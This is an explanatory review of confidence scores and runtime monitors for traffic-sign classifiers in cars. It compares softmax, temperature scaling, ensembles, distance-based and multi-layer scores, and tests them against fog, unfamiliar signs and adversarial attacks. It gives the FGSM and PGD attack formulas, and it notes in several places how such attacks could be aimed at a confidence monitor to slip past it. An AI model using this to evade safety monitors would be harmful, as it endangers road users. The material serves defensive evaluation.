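# Testing confidence estimators for driving image classifiers with adversarial and out-of-domain inputs

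## What a confidence score is for in a driving classifier

Traffic sign recognition is a driver-assistance function that uses a forward-facing camera and software to identify road signs and what they mean. Carmakers have sold it since about 2008, at first only for round speed limit signs. Current systems rely almost entirely on deep neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from numerical weights fitted to labelled example images. The last stage is usually an image classifier, which assigns every picture one class from a fixed list, such as "stop" or "speed limit 30", whether or not that class is correct. A confidence estimator gives each answer a score, meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be correct, so that the rest of the vehicle can treat doubtful readings differently from sound ones.

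### From the camera to the planner

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) describes Edge-TSR, a traffic sign recognition system that runs on a small computer on the dashboard. On every third video frame, a detector searches the whole picture for anything that looks like a sign and draws a box around it, without deciding which sign it is. The software discards boxes smaller than 15 by 15 pixels, adds a margin to the rest, cuts them out and scales each cutout to a fixed size. The classifier then assigns each cutout to one of 41 Indian sign classes, with a score between 0 and 1. A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame and collects successive readings of the same physical sign in one list.

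Edge-TSR uses the confidence score to decide when to lock a sign's label. It keeps the last five readings of each sign and locks a label once at least three of them agree and their mean score exceeds 0.6. It replaces that label only after a different one has appeared three times with a mean score more than 0.05 higher. A low-scoring reading can appear briefly on the display, but it never becomes the locked label.

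Edge-TSR only displays its sign reading. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) uses the reading to make driving decisions in a simulated platoon of vehicles following a human-driven leader. The predicted class gives a numerical speed limit, and a separate check compares the incoming image with the training images to produce a yes-or-no reliability flag. A Bayesian network, a graph of linked probabilities, combines both with the car's speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the quality of the distance sensors to select one of six states. In the best state, the car drives normally, while the middle states call for caution or braking. The last state applies when the flag marks the sign reading as unreliable, and the car then switches to a simpler mode, such as a reduced form of adaptive cruise control.

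That switch is a fallback, an action the vehicle takes when it rejects a prediction. The score and the threshold that triggers the rejection together make up a monitor. *Online Black-Box Confidence Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Woitschek and Schneider, 2022) lists several other fallbacks. The car can let a backup system override the classifier, slow down, or hand control to the driver. It can also run a more specialised model for the next few frames, which is useful because the onboard computer cannot run all the specialised models all the time.

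Each of these has a drawback. A failure analysis in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) lists abrupt braking or acceleration as a possible result of a misread sign, but it also lists the case where the recogniser produces no output and the car fails to respond to a crucial sign. A monitor that rejects too much makes the second hazard more likely. The other sensors can do little to help. Lidar measures shape and distance, and *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023) points out that it cannot correct a sign that the camera system has misread. Navigation maps often store speed limits, which gives some cross-check for speed-limit signs.

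This use of a confidence score assumes that the driving software is built in stages. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, divides the software into perception, planning and control. Each layer feeds the next with little or no human oversight in between, so an error in perception can affect braking. The paper also describes a trend towards end-to-end models that turn camera images directly into driving commands. Such a model may produce no sign labels for a per-sign confidence score to apply to.

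### The softmax score

The usual baseline comes with the classifier at no extra cost. A network with $K$ classes ends in $K$ raw numbers called logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, one per class. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier chooses the class with the largest $p_k$, and that value is the softmax score. The score has the form of a probability, but the formula does not ensure that it matches the chance that the chosen class is correct.

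The exponential is one reason, since it turns a modest lead in logits into near-certainty. With 43 classes, if one logit is 5 above the others and the others are equal, the score is 78%. A lead of 8 gives 98.6%. The score also depends only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 10 from every logit leaves it unchanged, so a picture that fits no class well can score as high as a clear example of one. And because the values must add up to one over the known classes, there is no share left for "none of these".

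*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise a mean softmax score of 91%, while its wrong answers on ordinary test digits averaged 86%. The paper also found that correct answers tended to score higher still, which is why the softmax score remains the baseline. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a randomly picked correct answer outscored a randomly picked wrong one about 93% of the time. A score that is a poor estimate of probability can therefore still rank answers decently, and a monitor with a well-chosen threshold depends mostly on that ranking.

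Because the score is a poor probability, it is hard to choose a threshold for it. A classifier is well calibrated if, of the answers it scores at 80%, about 80% are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that calibration had been getting worse even as classification error fell, and neural networks came to be described as overconfident. That description no longer holds as a general rule, because *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that several newer image models score themselves too low on ordinary data. One of them, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly, with an average gap of 9.4 percentage points between score and accuracy. An older vision transformer classified 81.8% correctly, with a gap of 3.8 points. These are general photographs (the rest of the study used medical images), so the figures do not carry over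 to road signs, but a threshold such as 0.6 probably has no fixed meaning from one network to the next there either.

### The German benchmark

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) is the standard test bed for sign classifiers. *Man vs. Computer*, by Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, describes how they built it from about ten hours of daytime video filmed on German roads in 2010. They labelled 2,416 physical signs in 70 classes, dropped the classes with too few usable recordings, and kept 30 images of each remaining sign, taken as the car approached it. This left 43 classes and 51,840 images, some only 15 pixels across.

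Classifiers make so few mistakes on clean GTSRB images that a confidence estimator has very little to catch. People get 98.84% right on average, and the best entry listed in the Institut für Neuroinformatik's *GTSRB results*, the organisers' leaderboard, reaches 99.71%. The test set holds 12,630 images, so a classifier at 99.3% makes fewer than 90 mistakes. Those mistakes are also not independent of one another. Stallkamp and colleagues traced more than 15% of the winning entry's errors to a single overexposed right-of-way sign.

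The benchmark also leaves out most of the pipeline. Each image shows one sign with a narrow margin around it, so the classifier does not have to find the sign. Institut für Neuroinformatik's *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark* covers that step separately, with 900 images containing zero to six signs each. The organisers shuffled the test images so that an estimator cannot use the fact that thirty of them show the same sign at decreasing distances. The benchmark includes no junctions, lanes or vehicles ahead. Every image belongs to one of the 43 classes, so "none of these" is never the right answer.

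The Edge-TSR work shows how much the missing parts matter, though on Indian roads. Mishra and colleagues tested three published recognisers on curated still images and on the raw night-time videos from which the stills came. On the videos, detection scores were 20 to 30 percentage points lower and classification accuracy was 17 to 21 points lower. The camera and routes were the same, but the curators had discarded frames with severe glare or motion blur, which a car would still have to process.

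### Three departures from the training data

Woitschek and Schneider trained a classifier on GTSRB, measured 99.3% accuracy on the benchmark's test images, and then tested it on three kinds of input that the benchmark lacks.

In-domain shift is a change in how images of known classes look, caused, for example, by a new camera or fog in front of a 30 km/h sign. Woitschek and Schneider simulated different environmental conditions by transforming real sign images, creating 500 new images for each of the 43 classes. Accuracy dropped to 92.9%.

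An out-of-domain input is an image whose true class the classifier never trained on. Their example was a set of Chinese road signs from which they had removed every class that also occurs in GTSRB. (Many papers say "out-of-distribution" and often count the foggy sign under the same name, which causes a good deal of confusion.)

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image computed to alter the model's output. A perturbed photograph of a stop sign may look the same to a person, but the classifier may label it as a speed limit sign.

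These cases call for different responses. The classifier was still right on about 93 in 100 of the shifted images, so a monitor that rejected every unusual-looking image would discard about 13 correct readings for every wrong one. If the answer on the foggy sign is correct, the car should keep it. No available answer can be correct for the Chinese sign, so the car should reject all of them, and the ideal score is zero. The perturbed stop sign is an intermediate case because its true class is on the list, and the car should keep the answer only if the classifier still reads the sign correctly despite the change.

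Detecting an image unlike the training data and detecting a wrong answer are separate tasks, and Hendrycks and Gimpel treated them that way from the start. The reliability flag in Arshadizadeh and colleagues' simulated platoon does only the first, so thick fog could well trigger it even when the classifier has read a sign correctly.

A softmax threshold has the opposite weakness. In rain footage from Mishra and colleagues, correctly read signs scored between 85% and 93%. In another video, Edge-TSR labelled a decorative blue roadside board with lettering as a "direction" sign at 89%. Any threshold high enough to reject the board would also reject some of the signs in the rain, and the system's own threshold of 0.6 would lock in the wrong label. Two unfamiliar direction boards scored only 50% and 52%, so the score does sometimes drop when it should. Mishra and colleagues chose these frames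 as illustrations, so the frames cannot be used to estimate a failure rate.

Woitschek and Schneider look for one confidence score that behaves sensibly under all three kinds of departure. They rule out a separate detector for each kind because that would take too much computing power and time in a car.

### Two gradient attacks

An adversarial perturbation, unlike fog, is deliberately calculated, and two calculations serve as the standard tests. Both start from the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which training is meant to reduce. The loss is large when a network with weights $\theta$ gives image $x$ a low probability for its true class $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows how the loss would change if each pixel value increased slightly. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the most an attack may change any pixel value. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 8 allows a pixel value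 of 100 to become anything from 92 to 108.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

An attacker can use a single gradient computation to find which direction of change in each pixel value increases the loss, then move every value by the full $\varepsilon$ in that direction. This works because small changes add up. If a unit in the network sums $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$, a perturbation matched to the signs of the weights shifts the sum by $\varepsilon m n$, and $n$ runs into the thousands even for a small colour image. On handwritten digits, with $\varepsilon$ at a quarter of the brightness range, one network misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed images with an average softmax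 confidence of 97.6%, although people can still read digits altered that much.

Projected gradient descent, PGD, repeats the step. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, it reads:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, usually smaller than $\varepsilon$, and $S$ is the set of allowed changes, in which no pixel value moves by more than $\varepsilon$. After each step, the projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel value outside the allowed range to the nearest allowed value. Because PGD recomputes the gradient at every step, it can follow curves in the loss that FGSM misses by using the gradient at only one point. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images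 and found that the final losses were close together. From this they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture concerns the classifier's loss. The same loop can attack a confidence score if the score replaces $L$, but their experiments did not test this.

### Who can see inside the model

Both formulas need the gradient, and computing it exactly requires the network's weights. An attacker with white-box access has those weights, while one with black-box access sees only the model's outputs. The black-box attacker can still train a substitute network on those outputs, compute perturbations on the substitute and try them on the target. Pavlitska and colleagues trace this method on GTSRB back to 2017, and their survey includes black-box attacks with printed stickers and shadows on real signs. On the photographs of CIFAR-10, a network that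 Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attack kept 46% accuracy against white-box PGD and 64% against the weaker black-box version.

Woitschek and Schneider, who work at the German parts supplier ZF Friedrichshafen, describe a car's perception system as a combination of components from different firms. Suppliers typically keep the architecture and weights secret and pass on only the final output, which in the strictest case is just the top class. The carmaker then has no logits or softmax score, and it cannot retrain the network to produce a better score. Even if every supplier provided a score, the carmaker could not be sure that 0.9 from one component meant the same as 0.9 from another.

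The carmaker can still query the component again, for instance with slightly altered copies of the image, to see whether the class changes. Anyone who gets hold of the component can do the same. An attacker who took the time to train a good substitute would also have the substitute's gradients to work with, while the carmaker has only class labels.

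## How confidence scores are computed

A carmaker that receives only class labels from its supplier cannot compute most published confidence scores. Some require the logits, while others require the activations (the numbers that units in the network's inner layers produce), the training images, or permission to retrain the network. Scores also differ in how many forward passes (runs of an image through the network) they take. Each relies on an assumption about how a misread or unfamiliar image differs from an ordinary one, and fog or an attacker may violate that assumption.

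### Rescaling the output

Temperature scaling adjusts the softmax score with a single number $T$, which divides every logit before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Engineers choose $T$ on labelled images held out from training, so that the scores match the accuracy as closely as possible. A $T$ above 1 lowers the scores and a $T$ below 1 raises them. In the earlier example with 43 classes, a logit lead of 8 gave a score of 98.6%. With $T = 2$, the lead shrinks to 4 and the score falls to 56.5%. The order of the logits stays the same, so the classifier's answer doesn't change. The method requires one forward pass and no retraining.

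Temperature scaling assumes that images on the road behave like the held-out ones. If fog cuts accuracy from 99% to 93%, a $T$ fitted on clear images still applies the old correction. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, rate temperature scaling as a strong baseline that needs almost no extra computation, but warn that calibrated scores can still be high for wrong answers under shift. Temperature scaling also does little to improve the ranking of answers by confidence, which matters more to a monitor. With two classes the ranking cannot change, and with more classes some pairs of images swap places.

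ODIN, a detector for out-of-domain inputs, combines temperature scaling with a small change to the image. DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, describe this change as FGSM used in the opposite direction, since it makes the predicted class $\hat{y}$ more likely:

$$\tilde{x} = x - \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, \hat{y})\big)$$

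The score is the temperature-scaled softmax score of $\tilde{x}$. Images of known classes tend to move closer to their predicted class than out-of-domain images do, which makes the two groups easier to separate. ODIN needs one forward pass to find $\hat{y}$, a backward pass for the gradient and another forward pass for the score. It needs no retraining, but it does require tuning $T$ and $\varepsilon$, and white-box access to compute the gradient. Its weakness is assuming that a strong response marks a familiar image. PGD has already followed gradients towards a wrong class, so a perturbed stop sign may well respond like a familiar example of that class.

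The energy score also uses the logits, but it keeps their overall size:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{k} e^{z_k/T}$$

The energy score is computed from the logits, and higher energy means less trust in the prediction. Subtracting 10 from every logit leaves the softmax score unchanged but raises the energy by exactly 10, so the energy can reveal an image that fits every class poorly. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) first subtracts each class's average logit, because some classes receive larger logits than others regardless of the image. Computing the score takes only one forward pass. However, an attack that raises the logit of a wrong class lowers the energy, which makes the image look more familiar.

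### Ambiguous images and limited knowledge

A prediction can be uncertain because the image is ambiguous (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the classifier has not learned enough (epistemic uncertainty). *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Corbière, 2022) gives sun glare and raindrops as examples of ambiguity. If glare hides the digit that distinguishes a 30 sign from an 80 sign, more training images will not reveal it. Corbière's examples of epistemic uncertainty are a snowy road and a rickshaw. Both can be sharp in the image but unlike anything in the training set, so adding suitable training images would help.

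The boundary between the two is not fixed. Corbière shows two classes that overlap when the model has one measurement but separate when it has a second. The second measurement removes the ambiguity, although the model may need more data to fit. Gillis and Trappenberg likewise treat the split as a modelling convention rather than a property of the data.

Corbière doubts that a car always needs to distinguish between kinds of uncertainty, since high total uncertainty is reason enough to raise an alarm. The distinction could still affect the choice of fallback. Waiting can help with glare, which may clear within a few frames, but not with an unfamiliar sign, which stays unfamiliar as the car gets closer.

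### Repeated predictions

A single softmax score mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. Comparing several predictions for the same image can partly separate them, and these predictions usually come from Monte Carlo dropout or deep ensembles.

Dropout is a training technique that sets the outputs of randomly chosen units to zero. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it switched on after training, so each forward pass uses a different random part of the network. A network that already contains dropout layers needs no retraining. The 2026 paper *Don't Collapse Your Features*, for example, puts a dropout layer with a rate of one half before the final layer and runs 20 passes. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*, Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues got good results with 10 to 20 passes and slightly better ones with 100.

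A deep ensemble consists of $M$ networks trained separately on the same data from different random starting weights. Training time, memory and computation all grow $M$-fold. Ensembles commonly use five networks. Henne and colleagues saw a slight gain with seven and no further gain with more.

Either way, the result is $M$ lists of class probabilities. If $p_{m,k}$ is the probability that prediction $m$ gives to class $k$, the mean and variance for that class are

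$$\bar{p}_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{m,k}, \qquad v_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (p_{m,k} - \bar{p}_k)^2$$

Entropy measures how evenly a list spreads its probability, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$. With two classes it runs from 0 bits, when one class has everything, to 1 bit at 50:50. The entropy of the mean prediction splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + I$$

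The average entropy of the individual predictions represents uncertainty from ambiguity in the image. Subtracting it from the entropy of the averaged prediction gives the mutual information $I$, which measures disagreement between the predictions and represents uncertainty from limited knowledge.

Suppose five ensemble members classify an image as "stop" or "yield". The table lists the probability that each member assigns to "stop"; the rest goes to "yield". Entropies are in bits.

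| Image | Five "stop" probabilities | Mean | Variance | Entropy of the mean | Average entropy | Disagreement $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear stop sign | 0.97, 0.95, 0.96, 0.98, 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.0002 | 0.242 | 0.238 | 0.004 |
| Unfamiliar sign | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.137 | 0.971 | 0.511 | 0.460 |
| Badly blurred sign | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0 |
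| Yield sign that all five misread | 0.97, 0.95, 0.96, 0.98, 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.0002 | 0.242 | 0.238 | 0.004 |

The unfamiliar sign and the blurred sign have the same mean and total entropy but differ in variance and $I$. A monitor that used variance alone would accept the blurred sign, even though the ensemble members' predictions for it are close to chance.

The misread yield sign has the same figures as the clear stop sign. None of the formulas use the true class, so five ensemble members that agree on a wrong answer look as reliable as five that agree on the right one. An attack can plausibly make the members agree on a wrong answer, since a perturbation that fools one network often fools another, and ensemble members usually share an architecture and training data.

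Ensembles tend to do better than Monte Carlo dropout. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, networks with different starting weights converge to different solutions, while dropout samples stay close to a single one. They also report that the advantage narrows once the individual members are properly calibrated. Substitutes that need fewer computing resources may lose the diversity altogether. The members of BatchEnsemble, which share most of their weights, computed almost the same function.

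Dropout can fail in this way too. Henne and colleagues found hardly any variance between dropout passes in VGG16, a large image network, on all three of their datasets, including GTSRB. Adding more dropout layers did not help. They suspect that a network this large learns many redundant paths to the same output. When dropout affects only the final layer, the earlier layers run only once, which saves most of the computation. But if an attack has moved the features (the activations entering that layer) towards another class, every sample starts from the same misleading features.

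### Confidence as a training target

DeVries and Taylor train the network to produce a confidence score directly. They add a small branch that outputs a number $c$ between 0 and 1 next to the class probabilities. Since no training image comes with a correct value of $c$, they borrow an idea from exams, in which a student may ask for hints at a small cost. During training, the formula mixes some of the correct answer $y$ (1 for the true class and 0 for the others) into the network's probabilities:

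$$p'_k = c\,p_k + (1-c)\,y_k$$

The loss then charges for the hint:

$$L = -\sum_k y_k \log p'_k - \lambda \log c$$

A lower $c$ mixes in more of the correct answer, which reduces the first term of the loss but increases the second. With $\lambda = 1$, if the network gives the true class a probability of only 20%, the loss is 1.61 at $c = 1$. Lowering $c$ to 0.5 raises the mixed probability to 60% and reduces the loss to 1.20. If the network gives the true class 90%, the same change in $c$ raises the loss from 0.11 to 0.74. The branch receives the image's features but not the correct answer, so it can keep the loss low only by learning which kinds of image the classifier gets wrong.

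Differentiating the loss shows that a hint lowers it only if the true class has a probability below $1/(1+\lambda)$, which is 50% for $\lambda = 1$ and 91% for $\lambda = 0.1$. This helps explain why, in DeVries and Taylor's experiments, $c$ often drifted to 1 for every image as training went on. They therefore adjust $\lambda$ after each update to hold the average value of $-\log c$ near a fixed target. They also give hints on only half of the images, because the network otherwise tended to rely on hints for hard cases instead of learning to classify them.

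A large network can learn to classify every image in a small training set correctly, which leaves no mistakes for the confidence branch to learn from. DeVries and Taylor found that the branch then starts to give low confidence to easy images. They crop, flip and partly mask the training images so that the network keeps making mistakes. Traffic sign classifiers are so accurate on GTSRB that they probably need something similar.

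The method requires retraining, but it needs only one forward pass to compute a score. It assumes that mistakes on the road will resemble mistakes in training. The confidence branch uses the same features as the class output, so a perturbation that shifts those features affects both outputs.

Corbière trains a separate model, ConfidNet, to predict the probability that the classifier assigned to the true class, without changing the classifier itself. Engineers can compute this probability for labelled images, but not on the road, where the true class is unknown. It is a sensible target because a classifier that assigns 90% to a wrong class can assign at most 10% to the true one.

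Evidential networks change the output itself. In place of a softmax, the last layer produces a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k$ for each class. These amounts define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible lists of class probabilities. With $R = \sum_j (e_j + 1)$, the expected class probability and the usual measure of missing evidence are

$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{e_k + 1}{R}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{R}$$

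With 43 classes and no evidence, every class gets a probability of 1/43 and $u$ equals 1. With 400 units of evidence for "stop" and none for the rest, "stop" gets 90.5% and $u$ falls to 0.10. If "stop" and "yield" have 200 units each, both get 45.4% and $u$ is again 0.10. A single pass can therefore distinguish an image with a lot of conflicting evidence from one with very little evidence.

Henne and colleagues give the training loss as

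$$L = \sum_{k} (y_k - \hat{p}_k)^2 + \frac{\hat{p}_k(1-\hat{p}_k)}{R+1}$$

The squared term in the loss favours correct probabilities, and the other term is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, which shrinks as evidence accumulates. Neither term reduces the evidence for images from outside the known classes, yet the score depends on such images producing little evidence. Gillis and Trappenberg list overconfidence on inputs far from the training data as a known weakness, along with sensitivity to an extra loss term that limits the evidence. Prior networks address the overconfidence by adding out-of-domain images to the training set, which helps only to the extent that those images resemble what the car later encounters. Henne and colleagues could not get evidential training to work reasonably on GTSRB with either network they tried.

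### Distance from the training images

An image's features can be used as coordinates, making the image a point in feature space. Distance scores are based on the assumption that familiar images lie near training images of their class and unfamiliar ones do not.

Deterministic uncertainty quantification, DUQ, gives each class a centroid, roughly the average position of its training images. The score for class $k$ depends on the distance $d_k$ to that centroid:

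$$s_k = \exp\left(-\frac{d_k^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

With the width $\sigma$ set to 1, a distance of 0.5 gives a score of 88% and a distance of 3 gives 1%. These scores don't have to add up to one, so an unfamiliar sign can score close to zero for all 43 classes, which a softmax does not allow. DUQ takes one forward pass but requires retraining. Training includes a penalty that keeps the features sensitive to changes in the image, since the network could otherwise give unfamiliar images the same features as known ones.

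The Mahalanobis distance does a similar job for a network that already exists. Engineers compute the mean $\mu_k$ of the training features $f$ in each class and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the features vary together. The distance is

$$d_k^2 = (f - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f - \mu_k)$$

and it weighs a deviation more heavily in directions where training images vary little. The basic version takes one forward pass. Distances of this kind are less suited to finding ordinary mistakes. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) describes them as aimed more at out-of-domain inputs than at misclassification, and notes that elaborate scores have rarely beaten the simple softmax baselines at the latter. This makes sense, because a sign halfway between two known classes may be quite close to both.

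Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, compare the image with individual training images at every layer. After training, they store each layer's output for the whole training set. For a new image $x$, they find the $k$ most similar training images at each layer, with $k = 75$ in their tests, one of which used GTSRB. The count $a(x, j)$ is the number of these neighbours, over all layers, whose label is not the candidate class $j$.

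Papernot and McDaniel turn the count into a score by comparing it with the same count for labelled images held out for calibration. Their GTSRB test used 850 of these images. The score for a class is the share of calibration images whose count is at least as high. For example, a network with four layers yields 300 neighbours. If 30 of them have a label other than "stop", and 170 of the 850 calibration images have a count of 30 or more, "stop" scores 20%. The class with the highest score becomes the prediction, and they call that score its credibility. On GTSRB, this procedure classified 93.6% of the test images correctly, compared with 93.4% for the network alone.

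Deep k-nearest neighbours needs no retraining. It takes one forward pass plus a search for neighbours at each layer, and the car has to store the training images' activations. Papernot and McDaniel argue that this makes an attack harder to hide, because a perturbed stop sign should still have stop signs as neighbours in the early layers. An attacker can also target those layers, and Papernot and McDaniel discuss attacks that imitate another image's internal activations. Early layers respond to edges and colours, so a stop sign in fog may not have other stop signs as neighbours there, even if the classifier classifies it correctly.

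### Monitors of inputs and activations

Some monitors only check whether an input looks normal. Henne and colleagues give autoencoders and activation-pattern monitoring as examples, and caution that neither is sufficient alone because the classifier can also misclassify familiar inputs.

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image to a short code and rebuilds the image from it. It learns to rebuild ordinary traffic signs well by training on them. The monitor computes the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels and rejects the image if this reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, such as the level that 95% of the training images stay below. It does not use the classifier. This method assumes that unfamiliar images are hard to rebuild, but an unfamiliar sign with a simple shape may be easy to rebuild. Small perturbations are also hard to detect. Changing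 each pixel value by at most 8 on the 255-step scale produces a mean squared difference of at most 0.001 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the ordinary reconstruction error can easily hide a change that small.

An activation box holds the lowest and highest values that each unit in a chosen layer of the classifier takes over the correctly classified training images of one class. At run time, the monitor looks up the box for the predicted class and rejects the image if any unit's value falls outside its range. This takes one forward pass, plus two comparisons per unit.

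A strict rule that rejects an image if any unit leaves its range can reject many normal images. If a layer has 512 units and each has a 0.1% chance of leaving its range on a normal image, the rule rejects about 40% of normal images, assuming that the units vary independently. Engineers can widen the ranges or tolerate a few violations, but both make it easier for an attacker to create an image that passes. The rule also misses unusual combinations of values that are each within range.

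### A score from many layers

*Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, December 2025) introduces MACS, a single score for detecting misclassified, out-of-domain and attacked images. MACS works on a trained network without retraining and needs no examples of attacks or out-of-domain images.

The preparation runs once, on the training images. At each chosen layer, MACS reduces the activations to a short vector, keeping the directions that have the most effect on the layer's output. It then groups the vectors into clusters without using the labels, and records what share of each cluster belongs to each class. Suppose a new image belongs 80% to a cluster in which 70% of the images are stop signs, and 20% to a cluster in which 10% are. The layer's estimate for "stop" is $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 58\%$.

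The estimates from all layers form a map $G$, with a row for each class and a column for each layer. MACS also builds a reference map $P$ for every class by adding up the maps of training images that the network classified correctly and with a high softmax score. The confidence score is the similarity between the image's map and the reference map of the predicted class:

$$s = \frac{\sum_{k,j} P_{kj}\,G_{kj}}{\lVert P \rVert\,\lVert G \rVert}$$

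It equals 1 if the maps have the same proportions and 0 if they do not overlap. The assumption is that a misclassified image passes through the layers in a way that is unusual for the class it is assigned.

Capelli and colleagues tested MACS on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, not on driving images. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly picked trustworthy image scores higher than a randomly picked untrustworthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The two networks are VGG16 and ViT-B/16, a newer vision transformer. With the settings used here, the DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks stop soon after the predicted class changes.

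| Images to detect | VGG16: softmax | VGG16: MACS | ViT-B/16: softmax | ViT-B/16: MACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| House numbers (out-of-domain) | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Scenes (out-of-domain) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Carlini-Wagner attack | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| DeepFool attack | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| PGD attack | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.87 |

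The gain is almost entirely on PGD and a closely related attack called BIM, which make the network give wrong answers with high softmax scores. For ordinary mistakes, the softmax score, which needs no extra computation, ranks better on both networks. On VGG16, a method that compares predictions on filtered copies of the image did better than MACS against PGD, reaching 0.91.

The results look weaker with a fixed threshold, which is what a car would use. Capelli and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of correctly classified ordinary images. At that setting, MACS still accepted 73% of successful PGD images on VGG16 and 53% on ViT-B/16, while the softmax score accepted 85% and 71%. They also counted all blurred or otherwise corrupted images as inputs to detect, even those the network had classified correctly, although a car should keep the correct classifications.

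None of the attacks took MACS into account. Every step in computing the score is differentiable, so an attacker with white-box access could include $s$ in the PGD loop along with the classifier's loss. Although MACS needs only one forward pass, its calculations took about as long as the network on ViT-B/16 and nearly three times as long on VGG16.

The same experiments show that detectors that do learn from examples can fail on out-of-domain images unlike those they were trained on. With ViT-B/16, a multi-layer Mahalanobis detector reached an AUC of 0.99 on scenes when its training had included scenes. When its out-of-domain training examples were house numbers instead, its AUC on scenes fell to 0.03, meaning it ranked nearly every scene above the ordinary images.

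### Other recent estimators

*Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, 2026) describes GAPA, which also adds a score to a trained network and needs only a single forward pass. GAPA stores a compressed set of activations from the training images. In chosen layers, it gives each unit's output a variance that is close to zero when the input's activations are near the stored ones and larger when they are further away. Simple rules then carry these variances forward to the logits. For instance, a layer with weights $W$ turns input variances $v_j$ into output variances $\sum_j W_{ij}^2 v_j$. GAPA leaves the outputs themselves unchanged, so the classifier's predictions stay the same.

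For networks trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the out-of-domain images, GAPA raised the AUC from 0.885 to 0.931 on one network and from 0.924 to 0.953 on a deeper one. The main experiments include no attacks. Like other distance methods, GAPA would give a low variance to a perturbed image whose activations end up among the stored ones. *SegWithU* (2026) adds a small uncertainty module to a frozen network and also needs one pass, but it is designed to outline structures in medical images.

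Other new methods need more passes through the network. TriScore, for example, takes three forward passes and three partial backward passes. It combines the energy score with a measure of how close the image is to a change of class, and with the change in the prediction after a horizontal flip or a mild crop. Gursoy and Mansard report that TriScore had a higher average AUC against attacks than the existing detectors they compared it with on four general image networks, although the attacks were not designed to evade TriScore. They also warn that flips are unsafe for classes that depend on orientation, digits or text. A large share of road sign types fall into these classes. For example, a mirrored "keep right" sign looks like a "keep left" sign.

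*SpatialUQ* (2026) compares the prediction for the whole image with the average prediction for five fixed crops. The method takes six forward passes and uses only the class probabilities. A crop could cut off a digit on a speed limit sign, so the crops would need to be chosen carefully.

### Access, retraining and passes

If the classifier outputs only class labels, reconstruction error is the only estimator described here that works, because the autoencoder does not involve the classifier. The carmaker could instead query the classifier on noisy copies of the image. If the supplier shares all the class probabilities, the carmaker can also use temperature scaling, because their logarithms differ from the logits only by a constant, which does not affect the softmax output. The energy score depends on that constant, so computing it requires the logits.

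| Estimator | Access to the classifier | Training or preparation | Forward passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | Top class probability | None | 1 |
| Temperature scaling | All class probabilities, or logits | Fit one number on labelled images | 1 |
| Energy score | Logits | None | 1 |
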